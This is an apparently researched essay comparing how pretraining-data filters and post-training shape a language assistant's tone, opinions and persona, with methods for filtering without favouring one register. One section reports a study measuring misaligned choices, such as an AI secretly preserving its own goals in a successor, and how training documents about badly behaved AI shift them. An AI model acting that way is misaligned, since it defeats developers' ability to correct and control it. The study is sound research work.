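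In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how the post-trained models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent personas internally. They had each model play 275 roles while answering the same 240 questions, and averaged the network's internal activity for each role. In all three models, the direction along which these averages differed most ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator and consultant. The default assistant, with no role to play, was almost at the consultant end.

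The main directions in a base version of Gemma were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version, and the researchers infer that models inherit them from the pretraining corpus. However, the base model was only given texts that the post-trained model had written, and any network that can distinguish a bard from a reviewer might sort those texts in a similar way. A separate test is more convincing because amplifying the assistant direction in base models mainly promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches, so something like the assistant's character probably exists before post-training.

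In Gemma, the second direction ran from informal roles, such as bartender and podcaster, to systematic ones, such as theorist and summarizer. The default assistant fell between the two, so being an assistant and being formal appear to be partly separate traits, at least in this model. Lu and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, so their results can't show whether a filter would move the assistant along either direction.

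### What a filter would do to the odds

Suppose that a base model has learned two personas who answer health questions, an impersonal expert and a friendly peer. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the expert will answer a particular prompt:

odds after the prompt = odds before the prompt × P(prompt | expert) / P(prompt | peer)

Before filtering, the expert and peer personas are equally common in the corpus, so the odds are 1:1. A filter that keeps the expert's pages at four times the rate of the peer's moves the odds to 4:1. If a user asks "How should I treat a burn?" and this wording is equally likely to come before either persona's answer, the odds stay at 4:1 and the model answers as the expert 80% of the time.

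Suppose the user writes "ouch, burnt my hand on the oven lol, what do I do", and this message is ten times more likely to come before a reply from the peer. The odds become 4:10, so the peer answers 71% of the time.

| Evidence | Chance of the expert, unfiltered | Chance of the expert, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | 50% | 80% |
| A casual question, ten times likelier with the peer | 9% | 29% |
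| A neutral question after 20 training answers, each 1.5 times likelier from the peer | 0.03% | 0.12% |

In the last row, post-training counts as more evidence of the same kind. Twenty independent answers that each favor the peer by a factor of only 1.5 together multiply the peer's odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The filter still makes the expert four times as likely, but nobody would notice the difference between 0.03% and 0.12%. If the training answers favored the expert instead, both models would almost always answer as the expert.

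The filter's full effect would survive only where the post-training example answers don't distinguish between the two personas. Every example answer has a tone, which is a problem for the idea that filters set an assistant's tone. The examples are much more likely to leave out some situations, such as an unusual moral dilemma, and the filter's effect could survive there.

### Where the premises may fail

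The example assumes that the model has learned two speakers. It may instead have learned two registers that the same speaker could use. A filter that removes casual writing would then change how often the model writes casually without changing the character behind the text. The work on the assistant axis provides some evidence that models learn characters, but the roles in it, such as bard and consultant, also differ in register.

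A more practical difficulty is choosing the right starting odds. An assistant always responds to someone, so the composition of the whole corpus matters less than the composition of the text that follows questions. Wettig and colleagues' retention rates, from the earlier comparison of formats, show how much this choice can matter. Suppose that knowledge articles represent the expert and that the odds start at 1:1:

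| Text that represents the peer | Odds after FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Odds after DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | About 8:1 for the expert | About 1.3:1 for the expert |
| Question-and-answer forums | About 3:1 for the expert | About 1.7:1 for the peer |

Even the direction of the DCLM classifier's effect depends on where the model learned to sound like a peer. Neither forums nor knowledge articles are quite the right choice for that source, because experts also write on forums and knowledge articles seldom answer a particular person.

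Post-training may also do more than revise a model's beliefs about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of the hypothesis, in which a post-trained model is still a pure predictor with only those beliefs changed, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one of their tests, a user describes a pleasant task for heads and a harmful one for tails, then starts to report the result of a coin flip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model was typically close to even across many variants of the test, so post-training had changed the model's predictions even for the user's part of the conversation.

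The hypothesis also doesn't predict how much post-training it takes to override what a model learned earlier. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like their base models, but they hadn't noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Changing what a corpus says about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models behave worse when their training data describes badly behaved AI, and whether the effects of changing the pretraining data can survive post-training. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

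For some models, the researchers removed text about AI using a keyword list, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For others, they added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the tokens. All the models then received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

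The main test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents were also based on. The post-trained figures are for models prompted to act as AI assistants.

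| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Text about AI removed and documents about well-behaved AI added | 4.2% | 10.6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by about 14 points in the base model and 10 after post-training. Without the instruction that the model was an AI assistant, the difference after post-training was only 4 points. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect. With those documents in the data, removing other text about AI lowered the rate after post-training by less than 2 points, and raised it slightly when the instruction was omitted.

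Training on the documents about badly behaved AI produced a base model that behaved worse than the one trained on ordinary DCLM text, but a finished assistant that behaved better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Whatever the cause, this result is a reason not to predict an assistant's behavior from its base model. A filter that made a base model more formal could, in principle, make the assistant less formal.

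The researchers also gave the models a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Base models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy but differed little in the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the effect on personality. The post-training examples barely addressed the dilemmas in the main test, since their safety material was mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users. That fits the Bayesian example, in which pretraining has the most influence where post-training provides little evidence.

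Personality persisted less than the choice between two plans did, and because personality is closer to tone, this weakens the case that filters shape assistants' tone. But these multiple-choice tests don't measure how the models write. Each condition also had only one training run, and the published error estimates cover only changes in prompt wording.

Adding stories with friendly AI characters, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than adding dense, article-like documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues point out that the articles were closer to the test and that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. Register might have contributed, but the experiment can't separate it from content.

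Every model in the study started from the same filtered DCLM text, and the keyword list selected text by subject, so the study didn't vary a quality classifier. It offers evidence about quality filters only by analogy. Removing 9% of a corpus can change an assistant's choices, but less than adding a small amount of text aimed directly at those choices does.

### Putting the assistant's voice into pretraining

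Minder and colleagues took 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, an open corpus, and inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents. Each comment responds to the preceding text in the first person, as an assistant that follows a written set of values. A special marker indicates the change of speaker. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training data.

The researchers trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One had comments throughout pretraining, another had them only in the last stage, and a third had none. A fourth learned nothing from documents that a classifier had rated as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. All versions then received the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations, with answers written in the voice of the inserted persona.

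Models trained with comments from the start made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas and ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The other models, including the one trained with the harm filter, favored learning and creativity, so removing harmful text didn't change values the way the comments did.

| Test | Advantage at 1.7 billion parameters | Advantage at 3 billion parameters |
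|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Harder questions about the written values | About 7 points | 14 points |

These figures compare comments throughout pretraining with comments only at the end. The larger model also had five times as much training data, so the growth isn't due to size alone. Small experiments may miss some effects of pretraining, so weak results in small models aren't enough reason to dismiss filters.

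The advantage on risky choices largely disappeared when the researchers replaced post-training answers that matched the inserted persona with the original answers to the same prompts. They call this connection between the two training stages persona binding. If tone works the same way, a filter could make one kind of speaker more prominent in the base model, but ordinary post-training might never make the assistant sound like that speaker.

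Some of what the model learned from the comments carried over without examples in post-training. The comments cite numbered articles from the written values, so the researchers could remove every post-training example that cited certain articles. The model with comments throughout still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never cited them.

Raising the proportion of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% had a similar result. The models got better at resisting attempts to get harmful answers, which is what the examples teach, but their choices in dilemmas changed little.

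In a smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models, comments in the third person barely improved agreement with the written values compared with no comments. Grammatical person seems to matter when a model learns whose values a text expresses. Since FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps few personal blogs, it may remove much of the text that connects values to a speaker.

But that inference is weak. The special marker tied the comments to the assistant, and nothing similar ties a blogger's "I" to it. The third-person comments may have failed because they no longer matched the post-training answers, which used the first person. The researchers filtered text by harm and did not use another filter to vary its quality. They measured most of these effects by the probabilities models assigned to fixed options, so the results provide little evidence about tone.

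### Opinions

Researchers have studied the origins of political opinions in language models for longer than the origins of tone. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further pretrained existing models on partisan news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted in the political direction of the text. The experiment shows that pretraining text can change a model's opinions, but an entirely partisan corpus is much more extreme than anything a quality filter would produce.

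*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those Americans gave in opinion polls. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. Models that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people. This made post-training look like the main source of assistants' liberal opinions.

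More recent work attributes more of models' political leanings to pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from six open datasets and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left- or right-leaning documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
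|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Mid-training of Olmo 3 | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.3% | 4.46 |

Dolmino 3 is smaller and more heavily filtered than Dolma 3. It has proportionally fewer political documents, but nearly the same balance between left and right. Dolmino 3 also draws on a different mix of sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality filtering. Still, it gives no sign that stricter selection makes a corpus much more left-leaning.

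On a set of news articles, the two labeling models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the ratios could be too low. Because nearly all the documents are neutral, even a low rate of false labels would inflate the political count. If the models mislabeled just 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as political, those errors would make up about a sixth of the documents counted as political.

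Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the opinions of models trained on it. They asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides, on subjects such as free childcare, and measured how consistently the models supported or opposed eight policy positions. For the training data, they calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a position and O is the number that oppose it. The stances of the models and the data had a correlation of 0.88. Most base models already showed this agreement with their data, and it persisted through post-training.

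The correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the opinions. The pretraining datasets also had very similar stances, so a model's opinions would probably correlate with those of a dataset it had never seen. This similarity leads Ceron and colleagues to suggest that differences in how developers select data may have little effect on overall political content.

These results may differ from those of the opinion-poll study because of the methods. Matching a model to a group of Americans is different from measuring whether it supports a policy, and the studies also tested different models. Post-training can still change a model's opinions, and the few political documents in Olmo 3's post-training data lean further left than its pretraining data. But neither study suggests that quality classifiers are a major cause of models' opinions.

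None of this settles how filters affect tone, because a filter could replace angry blog posts with calm policy papers without changing the balance between left and right.

### The case for post-training

The strongest direct evidence on prose points to post-training. In *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) gave models the openings of human-written texts, including news, fiction, blogs and academic articles, and compared the models' continuations with the real ones by counting grammatical features from Biber's work on register.

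The post-trained versions of Llama 3 wrote less like humans than the base versions did. Post-trained models used present participial clauses, as in "she cooled her wrist, *easing the pain*," at two to five times the human rate. They also used many more nouns made from verbs and adjectives, such as "reduction" and "effectiveness." A base model and its post-trained version share pretraining data, so no pretraining filter can explain the difference between them.

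Post-training alone can push a model toward a dense, noun-heavy style, which one might also expect from a filter that favors encyclopedias and textbooks. An assistant's informational tone is therefore poor evidence of such filtering.

This comparison may still underestimate pretraining's effect on tone. Each model received a long opening in a particular style, and base models are good at continuing a style. Their closeness to human writers is evidence that they can continue a prompt in its own style, but weaker evidence about their default tone.

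Post-training also trains the model directly in the assistant's conversation format. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the example conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total for pretraining and mid-training. But all of them were in that format, whereas a web page affects the assistant's answers only through what the model generalizes from it. Comparing token counts therefore makes post-training look much weaker than it is.

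Outside the conversation format, the assistant's voice can disappear. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation markers, it continued with computer code, as if the request were a line in a programmer's file. In their experience, post-trained models generally behave much like base models when the text isn't a conversation. Post-training shapes the assistant's side of a conversation, so the tone that users recognize is largely confined to it.

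Developers also choose parts of an assistant's tone deliberately. Marks and colleagues describe several ways to handle expressions of emotion, such as training the assistant to deny having emotions or to sound eager at all times. If a developer leaves these expressions alone, the researchers expect the assistant to imitate emotional language that was common in its pretraining data.

Post-training does not explain everything. In the tests of generated text, a classifier could still recognize a model's pretraining corpus after some post-training, although blank lines may have been the main clue. Filtering and post-training also overlap as explanations when a filter uses assistants' answers as its reference text, as DCLM's does.

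The studies that trained models from scratch also used fairly light post-training. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Minder and colleagues note that some companies now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. An effect of filtering that survives post-training in a small experiment might not survive reinforcement learning on that scale.

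### Which features each stage plausibly explains

| Feature | More plausible source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dense sentences full of nouns and participles | Post-training | These features are stronger in post-trained models than in their base versions |
| Courtesy, refusals and a steady helpful manner | Post-training | Example answers and feedback teach them directly |
| Human turns of phrase that nobody trained for | Pretraining | Human writers use them, and post-training has no obvious reason to add them |
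| The range of voices a model can imitate | Pretraining | Post-training covers far fewer kinds of writing |
| Political opinions | Both | They appear in most base models, but post-training can shift them |

Marks and colleagues quote an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that shows how the effects of pretraining and post-training can mix. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies." Claude has neither ancestors nor a body, so it presumably picked up this wording from the many people who write about human biology that way. The answer's headings and bold bullet points are more likely to come from post-training. A quality filter could affect how often a model uses "our," since popular science articles use it more than encyclopedias do, but nobody has measured this.

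How certain an assistant sounds is harder to trace to either pretraining or post-training. A filter could change how often a base model hedges, but post-training could then reward either confident or cautious answers.

An experiment could separate the effects of pretraining data and post-training on an assistant's default tone. Researchers would start with base models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, then train one copy of each on formal answers and another on casual answers containing the same facts. If the two casual assistants sounded alike and so did the two formal ones, post-training would have erased the filter's effect on default tone.

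The prompts should include situations that the example answers don't cover, such as a eulogy for a pet or an argument about a parking space. The Bayesian example predicts the largest difference between the filtered and unfiltered models in these situations. A filter might hardly change how an assistant explains a burn but still affect how it talks to someone grieving.

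## Ways to filter without favouring one register

Filtering changes which registers a base model learns from, whatever its effect on an assistant's tone. A developer who wants to keep more registers can still use quality classifiers, but compare pages only with others of the same kind, use more than one standard of quality, or rewrite low-scoring pages instead of discarding them. Researchers have tested these methods mostly with benchmarks rather than with measures of tone or register.

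### One threshold for each format

Suppose a developer has room for 10,000 pages from a crawl of 100,000. The pages come in three formats, and a classifier grades each page from 0 to 5. If 10,000 pages score 3 or higher, a single threshold of 3 would fill the space.

| Format | Pages | Pages scoring 3 or higher | Lowest score in the format's best tenth | Pages in the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
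| Reference articles | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4.2 | 1,000 |
| Blog posts | 50,000 | 3,800 | 2.8 | 5,000 |
| Forum threads | 40,000 | 200 | 1.9 | 4,000 |

The single threshold keeps 60% of the reference articles but only 0.5% of the forum threads, so forum threads fall from 40% of the crawl to 2% of the corpus. Keeping the best tenth of each format instead gives a corpus of the same size that is still 40% forum threads.

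The developer loses 5,000 reference articles that scored between 3 and 4.2, and gains 3,800 forum threads and 1,200 blog posts with lower scores. This makes the dataset less useful if the scores measure usefulness accurately. But if the classifier gives threads low scores for being conversational, many of them may be as useful as the articles they replace.

Setting a separate threshold for each format doesn't change how the classifier ranks pages within that format. A classifier that gives high scores to textbook prose will still select the forum threads that read most like textbooks, so the corpus could contain many threads but very little banter.

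A developer could train a separate classifier for forums, with highly voted threads as the positive examples and random threads as the negative ones. Both sets would be conversational, so a conversational register would not lower a thread's score. The classifier would still learn the voters' preferences, including any preference for a particular style.

Hand-written rules can also use looser thresholds. Li and colleagues lowered the minimum length from the usual 50 words to 25 for their corpus, CuraWeb. The 32-word forum reply about burns would pass their rule if it were a page of its own. With this and other changes, their rules kept 87.3% of documents, compared with 32.6% under the conventional thresholds.

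### Setting the proportions deliberately

A developer can also choose new proportions instead of preserving the crawl's. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and looked for the proportions that would work best on two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. They then took the pages that a quality classifier scored highest within each combination of topic and format, until they had the planned amount.

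To find the best mix of formats, they trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on a billion tokens with a different random mix. They fitted a regression model to predict a mix's loss on the benchmarks' correct answers, then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. They did the same for topics. Each set of 512 models took about 360 hours on H100 chips, which is little compared with what training a large model takes.

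With these proportions, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 54.2% to 56.2% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% for DCLM's. On HellaSwag, FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone had scored 56.0%, below random selection's 57.5%, but with the new proportions it reached 62.5%. Ranking pages within categories therefore doesn't have to lower benchmark scores. But the researchers didn't test the classifiers with the corpus's original proportions, so the gains may come entirely from the new mixture.

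That mixture isn't neutral between registers:

| Format | Share of corpus | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag | Best mix for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 26.4% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| News article | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
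| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |

The best mix for both tests raises tutorials and academic writing from about 6% of the text to 37%. Optimizing for either test alone increases the share of personal blogs, but optimizing for both reduces it, presumably because tutorials and academic writing take up so much of the mix. The researchers acknowledge that the predictions are sensitive to noise. A developer who wanted to protect forum text could fix its share first and use the search to set the other shares.

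The choice of categories also affects what gets balanced. When Wettig and colleagues used an algorithm to group pages by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the pages' content), the 24 groups matched topics much better than formats (normalized mutual information of 0.46 versus 0.13). Using 576 groups barely changed this. Balancing such groups would therefore mostly balance topics.

CuraWeb's sampling method may have this limitation. Li and colleagues grouped documents into about 49,000 clusters by their embeddings and gave each document a diversity score based on its position within and between clusters. This score makes up 40% of the sampling weight, and quality makes up the rest. In the company's own tests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on CuraWeb averaged 48.1% on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for DCLM and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu. CuraWeb's topics were about as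 evenly spread as DCLM's, but the researchers measured topics and word sequences, not registers.

### Scoring several qualities separately

A single quality score combines several properties of a page. With separate scores, a developer could, for example, select for facts and ignore style. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) scores text separately for writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs.

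They had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each quality, because its comparisons were more reliable than its ratings of single texts. They then trained a smaller model to give each text a score s, such that

probability that GPT-3.5 prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

A text that scores 2 points higher than another should win the comparison 88% of the time. The chance of drawing a text for the training set is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the text's score and τ, the temperature, controls how strict the selection is. A text with a 2-point advantage is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the other text at τ = 2, and 55 times as likely at τ = 0.5. Like OpenAI's random rule for GPT-3, this gives low-scoring text some chance of being kept.

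Scoring 260 billion tokens took the equivalent of 520 hours on an H100 chip, about five times as much computing per token as FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The researchers selected 30 billion tokens and kept each source, such as Wikipedia or books, at its original share. Web pages therefore competed for selection only with other web pages, which still left forum threads competing with articles.

Selecting for educational value gave the best benchmark results, raising average performance on ten tasks by 1.8 points over random selection, about as much as training for 50% longer. Selecting for writing style gave the best perplexity on held-out text but no substantial benchmark gain, so developers who care about benchmarks would lose little by not selecting for it.

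The selection still isn't neutral without the style score. The question about educational value mentions clear explanations and step-by-step reasoning, which favor some registers, and the Wikipedia-style rewriting test suggests that other educational scores also respond to how a text is written. The style question has its own biases. It combines "polished" with "beautiful" because the researchers found that "polished" favored academic writing and "beautiful" favored literary writing.

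Scoring documents on more criteria doesn't necessarily stop a filter from favouring one register. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 14, including professionalism, structural standardization and consistency of style. The researchers chose them by having GPT-4 explain why some documents were unusually easy or hard for a model to predict. A casual forum reply might lose points on several of these criteria just for being casual. The researchers selected top-scoring pages while preserving the mix of sources and of 15 domains, but the domains are fields such as medicine and law rather than formats. Their best model used one overall score, which loses the advantage of separate scores.

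Labeling the 35,700 documents that trained DataMan's scoring model cost $13,858, or about 39 cents each.

Requiring a page to pass several tests can widen the gap between registers. CuraWeb's model-based filter discards a page that falls below the threshold on any of four scores (writing, coherence, completeness and safety). Suppose 95% of reference articles and 80% of forum threads pass each test, and the tests are independent. Then 81% of the articles pass all four (0.95⁴), but only 41% of the threads do (0.8⁴). CuraWeb's tests overlap (the writing and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.69), which would make the gap smaller. Even so, the filter removed pages about online communities at a much higher rate than average, mainly for problems such as fragmented sentences, which are normal in casual conversation.

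*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* describes a model that labels a page's educational value, topic, format and reader level in one pass. The researchers then selected pages by educational value alone. Because the format labels already exist, other developers could set a separate threshold for each format without relabeling the corpus. However, the researchers warn that the model is less accurate on unusual kinds of text.

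### Combining classifiers with different reference texts

Two classifiers with different preferences can compensate for each other if a page needs to pass only one of them. Requiring a page to pass both would instead remove every page that either one rejects. Retention rates for the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, each set to keep 15% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, put limits on what either rule would keep, but the exact figures depend on how many pages both classifiers select.

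| Format | Kept if a page must pass either | Kept if a page must pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 63–92% | At most 29% |
| Creative writing | 43–53% | At most 10% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 22–30% | At most 8% |
| Personal blog | 17–28% | At most 11% |
| Product page | 5–9% | At most 4% |

The either-or rule keeps at least 43% of creative writing, while FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone would keep only 10%. It also keeps up to 30% of the corpus instead of 15%, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to raise both thresholds. The rule still drops any register that both classifiers score low. Keeping that register would require a third classifier, and someone would have to choose reference examples in that register. Running another fastText classifier takes little compute.

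*Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a corpus built by combining several classifiers and rewriting pages with a language model. Li and colleagues found that its topics were spread almost as evenly as Common Crawl's (an entropy of 4.38 bits against 4.44). This suggests that combining classifiers can preserve topic diversity, but the comparison doesn't separate the classifiers' effect from that of the rewriting, and it doesn't cover register.

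### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

A language model can also rewrite a badly written page so that its information stays in the corpus. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used an assistant model to paraphrase web pages in styles such as "like Wikipedia" or as questions and answers, then trained new models on both the originals and the paraphrases. For the same pretraining compute, perplexity improved by more than 10% on average across parts of the Pile, and accuracy on 13 question-answering tasks rose by more than 2%. The researchers attribute the gains partly to the paraphrases' style, which is closer to that of the tests.

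Later researchers have used similar styles. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes one set of prompts for clear, well-structured prose like Wikipedia's and another for conversational questions and answers. A model following the first set would turn the forum reply about burns into something like the encyclopedia entry. It would keep the 20 minutes of cool water but probably drop "Ouch!" and the question about when the burn happened.

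Rewriting can therefore make a corpus less varied in register even as it recovers information. Suppose 20% of a filtered corpus is conversational. If the developer doubles the corpus by adding encyclopedic rewrites of discarded pages, the conversational share falls to 10%. There can also be more rewritten text than original text. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite Portuguese pages in four styles, producing about 30 billion tokens from each set of 10 billion. Adding all the rewrites to the original pages would make a corpus that is about three-quarters rewritten text.

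Rewriting takes much more computing than scoring because the model has to generate every token of the new version. *RePro* (2025) presents a method up to 2.9 times as fast as the one in *Rephrasing the Web* and 87.2 times as fast as another method, ReWire. To check whether the extra computing was worthwhile, the researchers used the same total amount to train a comparison model on only the best original pages, repeated four times. The model trained with rewritten text still did better in all five categories of tasks.

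*Recycling the Web* (2025) measured the variety of wording in rewritten text by counting distinct pairs of neighboring words in samples with equal numbers of tokens. Original web pages had the most, closely followed by the paper's own rewrites, which were slightly ahead of Wikipedia-style paraphrases and question-and-answer text. But the Wikipedia-style paraphrases mostly clustered apart from the other text, which suggests that they resemble one another more than the word-pair counts imply.

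A varied vocabulary is a poor sign of varied registers. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, compares models' output with human texts of the same kind, such as emails. In every category, all the models had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts, although differences in length may explain some of this. The models still repeated themselves in other ways. Mistral Large, for instance, ranked near the middle of the models for vocabulary variety but often began its texts the same way.

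*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of post-training data, compares each text with the rest of its collection and finds that human texts are more diverse than synthetic ones, scoring 89.15 against 79.60. The two results are compatible because a text can use many different words and still resemble every other text in the collection.

Neither kind of count measures register directly. To measure it, researchers would have to label registers before and after rewriting, or count features such as pronouns, questions and hedges. A developer could have the model keep each page's register when cleaning it up, but the result would be the model's imitation of that register. Deas and colleagues found that C4, a corpus of web text, already contains imitations of African American Language.

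### The case for leaving the selection alone

A developer might reasonably decide that filtering without favouring one register isn't worth the effort. Filtering saves compute, and a larger share of forum threads leaves less room for text that raises benchmark scores more. Developers can also set an assistant's tone in post-training, where a small amount of data has a large effect. Speakers of a variety that filters remove may also not want a chatbot to write in it.

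Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested this last point in *Finding A Voice* with speakers of African American English (also called African American Language). They took 100 existing dialogues in areas such as healthcare and customer service and had three language models translate the chatbot's lines into African American English, at three levels of dialect strength. The speakers rated the chatbots on measures such as warmth, trustworthiness and whether they would want to use them. They often rated the text chatbots that used African American English lower than the one that used standard English.

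With speech, by contrast, participants favored chatbots that had an African American voice and used subtle features of the variety. The quality of the translations may explain part of the text result. At the highest strength, the models respelled words to imitate pronunciation more than three times per turn, which readers could easily find exaggerated. The participants also judged finished dialogues instead of talking to a chatbot themselves.

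Preferences also depend on the situation. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who mostly preferred mainstream English for formal uses such as email. They were more open to African American English in casual uses such as text messages, and often wanted to choose the variety themselves. In a separate test, models were given instructions and a few examples, and Black Americans judged the models' African American English as authentic as transcripts of real speech. Whatever filtering the developers used had therefore not removed the models' ability to write in that variety.

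These findings support leaving an assistant's default tone to post-training and the user's choice, but not removing the variety from the training data, because understanding a variety is different from producing it, as Deas and colleagues point out in discussing Finch and colleagues' results. A user who writes "He be driving" needs the assistant to understand that this means "He drives regularly", even if the user wants the reply in mainstream English. The same is true of registers. An assistant can answer a panicked, misspelled message about a burn in calm, complete sentences, but it has to understand the message first.

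Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb-Edu model predicted African American tweets poorly. This suggests that it learned less about the variety's words and grammar, though poor prediction doesn't necessarily mean poor understanding. Post-training could teach the model what it missed only if the examples included the variety. But a model may need fairly little text to understand a variety, so a developer might not have to preserve the variety's full share of the crawl. To find out how much is enough, researchers could train models on different amounts of several varieties, ask them the same questions in each variety, and compare their answers.

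### What a corpus's documentation could report

Wettig and colleagues argue that better documentation of pretraining data would help developers, policymakers and users see a model's likely strengths and weaknesses. For a filtered corpus, this documentation could include the retention rate for each register, dialect and group of authors at every stage of filtering. An overall rate can hide the fact that a language detector removed most of a dialect before the quality classifier ran.

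Li and colleagues report how many CuraWeb documents remained after each stage. The count fell from 39.1 billion to 34.2 billion after the hand-written rules, to 23.2 billion after the model-based filter and to 6.4 billion after further deduplication. They also show how topics changed during filtering. The same approach would work for registers, and classifiers that label formats are publicly available.

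Developers would need to label only a sample. If a filter keeps about 10% of forum threads, they could usually measure that rate to within 0.6 percentage points by tracking 10,000 random threads. They would need much larger samples for rare dialects, because Deas and colleagues' detector would label only about three in 10,000 random FineWeb documents as African American Language.

Since automatic labels can be wrong, people should check samples from before and after filtering. The corrected rate is

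retention rate = (labeled documents after × share correct after) / (labeled documents before × share correct before)

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 documents as dialect before filtering and 100 afterward, which looks like a retention rate of 10%. If the judges agree with 40% of the first set of labels and 80% of the second, the filter kept 80 of 400 correctly labelled documents, or 20%. This correction doesn't account for dialect documents that the detector missed.

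To check how a filter affects different groups of authors, developers could use what people say about themselves. *QuRating* does this by documenting how its scores affect the websites in *AboutMe*. Guessing a writer's race from a page would be less accurate and more intrusive. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American Language without its speakers' consent could put their privacy at greater risk.

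Developers who repeat high-scoring pages during training should report each register's share of the training tokens as well as its retention rate, because retention rates don't count the repeats.
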